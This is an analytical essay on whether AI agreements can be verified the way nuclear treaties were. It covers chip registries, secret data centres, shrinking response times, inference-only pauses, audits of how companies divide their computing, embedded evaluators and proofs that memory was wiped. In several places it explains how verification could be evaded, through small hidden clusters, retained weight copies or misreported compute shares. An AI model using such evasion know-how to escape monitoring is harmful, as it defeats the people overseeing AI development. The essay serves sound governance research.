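Supporters of AI agreements often argue that if rivals could verify limits on nuclear weapons, they can verify limits on AI. *If you can't trust, then verify* gives the usual reason, which is that tracking one scarce resource addresses most of the risk in both cases. That resource is fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb) for nuclear weapons and chips for AI.

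The argument holds only if inspectors can count whatever an agreement limits, cheats can't easily hide it, and its permitted and forbidden uses look different. Cheating must also take long enough for someone to respond, and inspectors must be able to do their work without learning too many secrets.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many researchers have criticized the comparison, objecting that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, involves many private companies and changes quickly. Hatz thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson.

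### Counting chips and models

Missiles are easy to count, and New START gave each one its own number. Chips are also separate objects, and very few factories make the advanced ones, but there are far more chips than missiles. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, while Epoch AI counted about 20 million frontier chips. However, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so inspectors could work building by building. An accurate count of chips also leaves less computing power for undeclared work.

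AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are a poor equivalent of fissile material. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. This is a strong objection to schemes that deny chips to other countries. It matters less for a registry, since China could make its own chips and still agree to register them. Inspectors would then have more factories to watch.

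Inspectors cannot count AI models the way they count missiles. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also leaves many copies on different chips and in saved checkpoints, and Barnett says that proving a developer has deleted them all is an unsolved problem. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that it was gone. An agreement can therefore limit chips or future training runs much more easily than models that already exist.

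### Hiding places

Some weapons are so large that a treaty limiting them needs no inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of early twentieth-century naval agreements, which relied on the belief that no country could build up a fleet in secret.

Fissile material is small, but its radiation can reveal it at a border. Ansari notes that chips give off no such signal. Large data centres are still conspicuous, and intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are, but satellites can easily miss sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips. Training a significant model costs at least tens of millions of dollars, whereas someone could write a cyber weapon on a computer worth a few hundred.

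Nuclear inspectors missed whole facilities even though nuclear material emits radiation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as countries that built secret nuclear sites under the IAEA's ordinary safeguards without the agency noticing. The negotiators who designed those safeguards seem to have assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, and that states would never accept wide-ranging inspections. Planners of AI agreements could also fail to prepare for secret sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten found that the search for hidden chips has received comparatively little attention.

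### Permitted and forbidden work

Inspectors at Votkinsk could tell a banned missile from a legal one by a 20-centimetre difference in the length of one stage. Nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can find out which they made by sampling the uranium.

A chip that serves customers can be switched to training a forbidden model within hours, and a visitor would see no difference. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large AI clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon.

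AI commitments have one advantage over arms control agreements when it comes to verification, because a verifier can re-run part of the work that a computer recorded, while an inspector can't re-run a uranium plant's past production.

Rules about how armies use AI are even harder to check. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives three reasons: the software is often too complex for inspectors to follow, nothing visible shows whether a person or an AI system controls a weapon, and armies keep their systems secret. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the parts relevant to the rule. To confirm that a person decides when a drone fires, they would study the software that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. They would leave the rest closed and assume that it contains AI.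 If a firing command could come from the closed part, they could not certify that a person was in control.

*Verification for International AI Governance* also rates the prospects for verification as worse for AI weapons than for data centres. It describes the prospects for weapons as limited even after five years of serious effort.

### Time to respond

Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator, thought verification was good enough if it caught any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (quoted by Mittelsteadt). Building up a missile force takes years, but in the earlier example, 20,000 chips finish a large training run in six weeks, and afterwards the developer needs only a few chips to use the model. Daley argues that a verifier has "information, not a warning" if it finds the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

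*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond shrinks during a pause. In its scenario, a leading country and a rival six months behind both stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips. At the start, the rival would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Two years later, with far more chips, it would need only 5.74 months.

The less time there is to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the rival's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but no agreement would be possible if it cost twice as much.

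These dates come from an illustrative scenario in which computing capacity doubles every six months, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not the secrets that monitoring might expose, so a real agreement could run out of time sooner.

### Software progress and limits on computing

Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA has kept its threshold at 8 kilograms for decades. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for training a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the lower figure but warns that the rate could rise if AI systems take over the research.

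The table applies both rates to the 20,000-chip run to show how many chips could produce an equally capable model in the same six weeks.

| Time from now | Computing needed falls threefold a year | Computing needed falls sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 year | 6,700 | 330 |
| 2 years | 2,200 | 6 |

The run would need fewer than 10,000 chips, and so become hard to see from above, within eight months at the slower rate and in about two months at the faster one. The faster rate may not last, but even the slower one would make a fixed cap obsolete within a few years.

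Of the four proposals with a hard cap in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, three leave a margin by also requiring licensing or monitoring from a hundredth of the cap. Software progress would use up that margin in about four years at the slower rate and in just over one year at the faster rate. Daley points out that reasoning models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by computing for longer before they answer.

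Governments could keep lowering the cap, but smaller runs are harder to find. They could also try to slow algorithmic research, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that caps on chips alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. It catalogued past algorithmic improvements and calculated how many needed less computing than various caps would allow.

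Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research itself, and suggests that inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI research, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. The interviews would be far less useful once AI systems could do the research.

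### What inspectors would learn

Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Disclosing a data centre's address looks like a small concession by comparison, unless the military uses its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that an inspector walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, equipment and cables, and advises states to keep AI chips away from military hardware so that such visits reveal nothing else.

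Verification data is a greater risk for AI laboratories than for missile forces. An inspector who counts the covered warheads on a missile learns one number, but months of records about chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and where its bottlenecks are. Daley warns that better analysis helps a verifier spy as well as detect cheating, and that future tools could be used on data collected today. An inspected party that fears this will share less. That raises doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement then demand more access, which makes the fear worse. Having a model's weights copied would also be a greater loss than revealing a missile's location, because the thief would have the model itself.

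Scientists can't settle how much doubt about compliance to accept. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

Sealed computers that report only a pass or a fail could ease this conflict. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that some earlier scholars who thought AI verification politically infeasible had not considered such tools. Daley regards the claim that these tools would withstand a hostile state as conjecture. Baker and colleagues expect that checks relying on chips and monitoring devices will remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress.

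### Optimists and sceptics

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, but few countries have seriously tested them. For example, neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more strategic weapons than their treaties allowed.

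Strong nuclear verification systems also grew out of weaker ones, so Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that states can quickly strengthen. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, similarly predicts that lighter measures will transfer to AI more easily than intrusive inspections. Starting small is risky, however, because nuclear safeguards improved most after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and the first serious failure with AI might come too late to learn from.

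The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, rejects the comparison. NIPP (2026) argues that AI is a general industrial capability, which governments can't count and cap like a class of weapons. It also expects China to cheat, because China is behind in models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. The difficulty of counting is a stronger objection to broad limits on AI than to a limit on a few very large training runs. The risk of cheating is a good reason to refuse an unverifiable pledge from Beijing, but it is a reason to refuse a verifiable commitment only if the checks would fail.

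A harder problem is whether both sides would want a deal. Daley calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. A lead in AI might become permanent, and a country that expected this would have little reason to accept limits.

The country that is behind may also object. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a freeze on AI the same way, even though NIPP sees a freeze as China's chance to catch up. *Verification for International AI Governance* acknowledges that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly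 restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

### Which failures better tools could fix

| What failed | In arms control | The equivalent for AI | Would a better proof or sensor help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Overestimates of Soviet nuclear tests | Rounding differences that could hide a false result | Yes |
| Access | Iraq before 1991, New START from 2022 | Chips in an unreported building, or a host that turns inspectors away | Only if the work shows from outside |
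| Interpretation | Iraq in 2003 | An alarm that nobody can explain | Partly |
| Response | North Korea, the INF Treaty | Proof of a secret training run, but no penalty | No |

Most of the technical work on AI verification, such as exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs, improves measurement, which was rarely what ruined arms-control agreements.

If a host cuts off access, equipment already installed can show when the reports stopped, but not what the chips did afterwards. Better tools help more with interpretation, because they make innocent faults rarer. But a developer that had lost its logs would face the same suspicion that Iraq faced over its missing records.

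No verification tool can make governments respond to a violation, and a violation is harder to undo with AI than with weapons. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and worked with the IAEA as it dismantled the programme. A developer caught with a forbidden model could cooperate just as fully and still be unable to prove that it had kept no copy.

### Companies under one government

Courts and regulators could enforce promises between American companies and deal with some failures that better tools can't fix, such as a company refusing to admit an inspector. In that case, a regulator with the right powers could seek a court order.

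Barnett recommends that governments protect employees who expose violations and require developers to report their models' abilities, any incidents and their stocks of chips. Governments could also station inspectors at the companies permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. AI Frontiers likewise prefers ordinary regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and international standards bodies to an agency modelled on the IAEA.

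The technology can also be simpler, because most American developers already trust Nvidia's chips. But a government has to want to use its powers, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they grow richer and more influential.

Domestic rules could also be counterproductive because they leave foreign rivals free to race. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk in the leading country lowered that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance of one worldwide. The ceiling slowed the leader late in the race, when the rival could catch up, with very capable systems of its own. This result assumes that the rival keeps racing, which a domestic regulator cannot prevent.

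## Complete verification schemes and the tests so far

No single tool can establish all four claims that a verifier has to check, so complete schemes combine several tools. How many they need depends on the promise. A company that says it has moved chips from research to customer service has much less to prove than a country that says it has stopped training.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for agreements between states and divided it into six layers. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a state that cheated would have to evade all six.

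| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | AI chips log traces of what they run | A verifier may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments, combined with re-runs | Analysis needs a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
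| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals, hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The sensor layer relies on re-runs to test whether jobs were declared accurately, and on meters to test whether those jobs account for the data centre's total energy use.

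Suppose each of the six layers had a 30% chance of exposing a violation. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one exposed it would be 88%. But some layers would probably fail together. A government that turned inspectors away, as Russia did under New START, could also disconnect the taps and sensors, stop the chips from reporting and forbid interviews. That would leave only whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and the chance would fall to 51%, although refusing inspections would itself be a warning.

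The three layers that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect them to provide some assurance with little preparation, whereas the three technical layers still need further research. It is unclear how much the human layers would achieve. If everyone who knew of a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 100 insiders would have a 63% chance of exposure, but one with 20 insiders would have only an 18% chance. A developer that used AI systems for most of its research might need very few insiders.

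Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, including how to protect whistleblowers from their own government. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. For example, researchers still need a way to show from network tap data that a cluster ran the claimed workload and nothing else.

### Which agreements could work today

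*Verification for International AI Governance* sorts the agreements that states might sign into five families. It rates how well states could verify one example from each family, and two from the regulation family, both today and after five years of serious effort.

| Family | Example | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what states know about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
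| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an emergency in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

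The agreements that states could verify today resemble ones they have made before. A joint institution, such as the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. Transfers of chips or knowledge face political limits because the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. None of these agreements would stop a member from racing in its own data centres, although a promise not to race is what rival developers most want to check.

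The five-year ratings already assume difficult conditions, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, training methods improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover.

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, sounds more optimistic. It lists the amount of computing, and its split between training and inference, among the things that states could verify today or soon. The difference probably lies in how hard the prover is assumed to be trying to cheat. Cankaya, in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, expects that checking only aggregate figures, such as the share of computing used for training, would not be enough between rival states.

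States that needed an agreement before the technology was ready would have to give inspectors more physical access, which Scher and Thiergart argue can substitute for immature technology. The resident inspectors at Votkinsk, for example, needed only fairly simple equipment. A state that let foreign inspectors live in its data centres and examine its code could do without a perfect network tap, but it would risk exposing many more of its secrets.

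The simplest scheme is to switch the machines off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who writes as a non-expert, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a building draws no power much more easily than they can tell what its chips are calculating. But a shutdown would cut off everyone who uses those data centres, and David argues that verification technology would let the data centres reopen.

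### Checking that chips do only inference

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's delay, proposes a pause that keeps AI services running. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would first agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, and each would publicly declare its computing infrastructure. New training runs would then stop worldwide, and verifiers would probably confirm this by checking that declared chips were doing only inference. A long negotiation would follow.

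*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips are used only for inference with permitted models. Verifiers could re-run a sample of the models' answers or ask for zero-knowledge proofs, and they would also have to account for undeclared work. The alternative is to verify training, for instance by checking that a run stays below an agreed number of calculations.

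The main argument for starting with inference is that the technology is closer to ready, since inference is easier to re-run than training and requires fewer network taps. The verifier could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Chips that answer questions mostly send and receive text, whereas chips that train a model together normally exchange large updates to its weights. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte update would take about 28 hours to send.

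Under a ban on all training, the two sides also avoid arguing about how to measure it. An inspector would not have to decide whether a run had used 9 × 10²⁴ or 11 × 10²⁴ calculations, because either would break the agreement.

Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't call it useless or want researchers to rush into verifying training instead. Even under Plan A, verified training would follow the pause, so the disagreement is about how much to invest in the first step.

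The warning is worth heeding because a verifier that can check only for inference can support a complete halt to new training, but not an agreement to train more slowly. Amodei has called a pause undesirable except as part of a verifiable global freeze, and many governments may also want some training to continue. If negotiators agreed to slow training but researchers had worked only on verifying inference, the two sides would have no way to check compliance.

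*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* judges that current prototypes of the method would probably be ineffective, because limits on communication between servers might not slow some kinds of training much. Confirming that a chip ran a permitted model also doesn't show whether the answers went to a customer or to a team designing the next model.

Chips outside the scheme are another weakness. If monitors covered 99.9% of the 20 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, they would still miss about 20,000, as many as in the earlier six-week training example. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that permanent pauses become riskier the longer they last because a secret project has more time to succeed.

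Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* takes a position close to Lui's. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building tools for checking inference, but it wants many teams to design systems for different claims. Its examples are claims that certain chips do only inference, that a company is using a particular model that has passed its safety tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. It wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

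### Reporting how a company divides its computing

American companies that want to slow down without stopping need a different kind of evidence. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company publish how much of its computing goes to making AI more capable. The company would then promise to keep that share low and use the chips for other things, such as serving customers. Their plan has four steps:

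1. The company logs every workload, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, when it ran and who was responsible. For research, it also records the code, the datasets and any other jobs that the work started. For inference, it records the model and the number of tokens, keeps a transcript unless the user's terms forbid it, and notes whether the output feeds into training.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and staff then sort the workloads into capabilities work and everything else, and the company estimates how much capacity was idle.
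3. It publishes the shares, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Capabilities work includes anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. In one example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing for this work, including 2% for customers' requests that later feed into training. In another, a company that is slowing down uses 20% for capabilities work and 51% for serving customers.

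The published sample of projects would help expose large errors. The company would pick projects in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing it labelled as other work was really capabilities work, 30 picks would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the true figure was 1%, the chance would be 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the mistake from a project's description, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities work.

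They also think this basic version is too weak to verify a real slowdown, when companies would be under strong pressure to make their figures look better. The company keeps the logs and sorts the workloads itself. Its executives might lie, or its staff might hide something from them. Even without lying, the company could drift towards the choices that produced the best number.

Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, though this is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate. If it means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. That would still be far below 66%, so the report would be accurate enough to confirm a large slowdown, but not to rule out a secret training run. For a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could finish the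 six-week run described earlier in about two weeks.

The same logs could help verify Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Dean and Larsen say their system could verify such delays. An auditor would need evidence such as a record of which staff used which model and which research jobs that model launched.

Dean and Larsen would give companies a reason to be honest by putting the figures in documents where false statements are punished. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, then moving to financial disclosures or a new regulation with real penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check their own staff more carefully if a false report could get them into trouble. Companies would also have to publish more about their computing than they do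 now.

A rival in the same country could rely on the auditor and the courts, but China's government would have little reason to trust either. Cankaya's doubt about aggregate figures applies here too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, still think it may be good to begin with American regulation and extend it abroad later, although Plan A puts the international agreement first. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In Gan's model, however, restraining only the leader raised the worldwide risk.

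Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so domestic measures are unlikely to be enough and an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has already adopted another approach, giving METR's evaluators the same sort of access as an employee. They can learn things that no computing log contains by asking why a team postponed a training run, reading the plans it made beforehand and noticing if staff disbelieve the official explanation. This access could provide the best available evidence on whether Anthropic's six-week delay changed anything.

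It is also harder for others to repeat. Two auditors with the same logs should arrive at similar figures for chip-hours, and can look for the entries that explain any difference. But evaluators who spent a month inside the same company might form different impressions, and an outsider would struggle to tell who was right.

A rival that relies on embedded evaluators has to trust that they are competent and independent, that the company showed them everything relevant, and that they could speak up if something was wrong. The last is harder to believe when the company can redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. Dean and Larsen's auditor would raise the same concerns if the company chose and paid the auditor, but the auditor would have a narrower question to answer, and outsiders could compare the published figures over time.

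OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, especially if METR had the same access to both companies. A Chinese developer, however, would have to rely on an American organisation. China could ask to send its own evaluators, but an American company would not want to give them employee-like access. Embedded evaluators are therefore useful mainly for promises between companies in the same country or in closely allied countries.

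### What engineers have built

Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on this technology as a small group. Many of them met in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 at a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development, held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended. They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or the data centres. According to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), funders also attended, and the workshop was held alongside a leading computer-security conference, whose researchers have much of the expertise the field needs.

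The schemes in this section are at very different stages.

| Scheme or component | Stage |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | In use since October 2026 |
| Provable memory wipes | Tested on small systems, with estimates for larger ones |
| Re-running work captured by network taps | Amodo is building a pilot |
| Tests against a hostile red team | Lucid Computing is running a testbed |
| Six-layer verification between states | Design, with many parts unbuilt |
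| Disclosure of computing shares | Proposal |
| Plan A's inference-only pause | Proposal |

Amodo Design's pilot combines parts that other researchers have mostly tested separately. The company describes it as a re-computation system on a rack of Nvidia H200s, with network taps to capture the traffic and DiFR to compare the original answers with the re-runs. A rack is far smaller than a data centre, but large enough to test whether the parts work together on real hardware. The company said the pilot was under way and did not report results.

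It has published results for one supporting technology, and they are mixed. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests a way to prove that a machine has erased its memory. If a verifier could have each group of chips wiped regularly and then loaded only with approved models, the prover would find it harder to keep the results of undeclared work from one period to the next. The verifier must be able to confirm the wipe without trusting the prover's hardware, which the test tries to achieve in three steps:

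1. The verifier sends a starting number, and the prover's machine uses it to calculate enough further numbers to fill its memory. Each number depends on earlier ones.
2. The verifier asks for the numbers stored at randomly chosen places.
3. The machine has to answer before a deadline. If it kept something else in its memory, it will have to recalculate the missing numbers, and it won't have time.

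The deadline in the tests was one millisecond. The processor could calculate about 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 before the deadline. Amodo therefore arranged the numbers so that recalculating any number the verifier might request would take at least 65,536 hashes, or about 1.6 milliseconds.

This security requires a lot of extra calculation. Filling 130 gigabytes of memory in the simplest way would have taken about 61 hours, because the processor had to calculate roughly 2,000 times as many numbers as it stored. Amodo cut the time by dividing the memory into smaller sections and working on them in parallel. It estimates from its measurements that wiping the working memory of one tray of GB200s, a later Nvidia system, would take about 43 minutes. If the verifier demanded one wipe a day, the tray would lose about 3% of its working time.

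Disks are slow to wipe. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours, so a daily wipe would leave no time for work. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once and to study data centres that keep their disks outside the trays.

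Some memory also has to stay unwiped, since the machine needs an operating system to carry out the wipe. On a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, Amodo erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. It expects to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped on a large system, but has not yet worked out how to wipe other data centre equipment, such as network switches. The company also corrected its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement.

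Lucid Computing, a start-up, has set up its testbed for that purpose. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, and a government-funded red team is trying to defeat the equipment. Amodo Design reports that the red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This independence makes a good result more believable, because an inventor might choose tests that the invention will pass. Baker and colleagues call for more red-teaming for the same reason. A determined state might still defeat a device that one red team could not.
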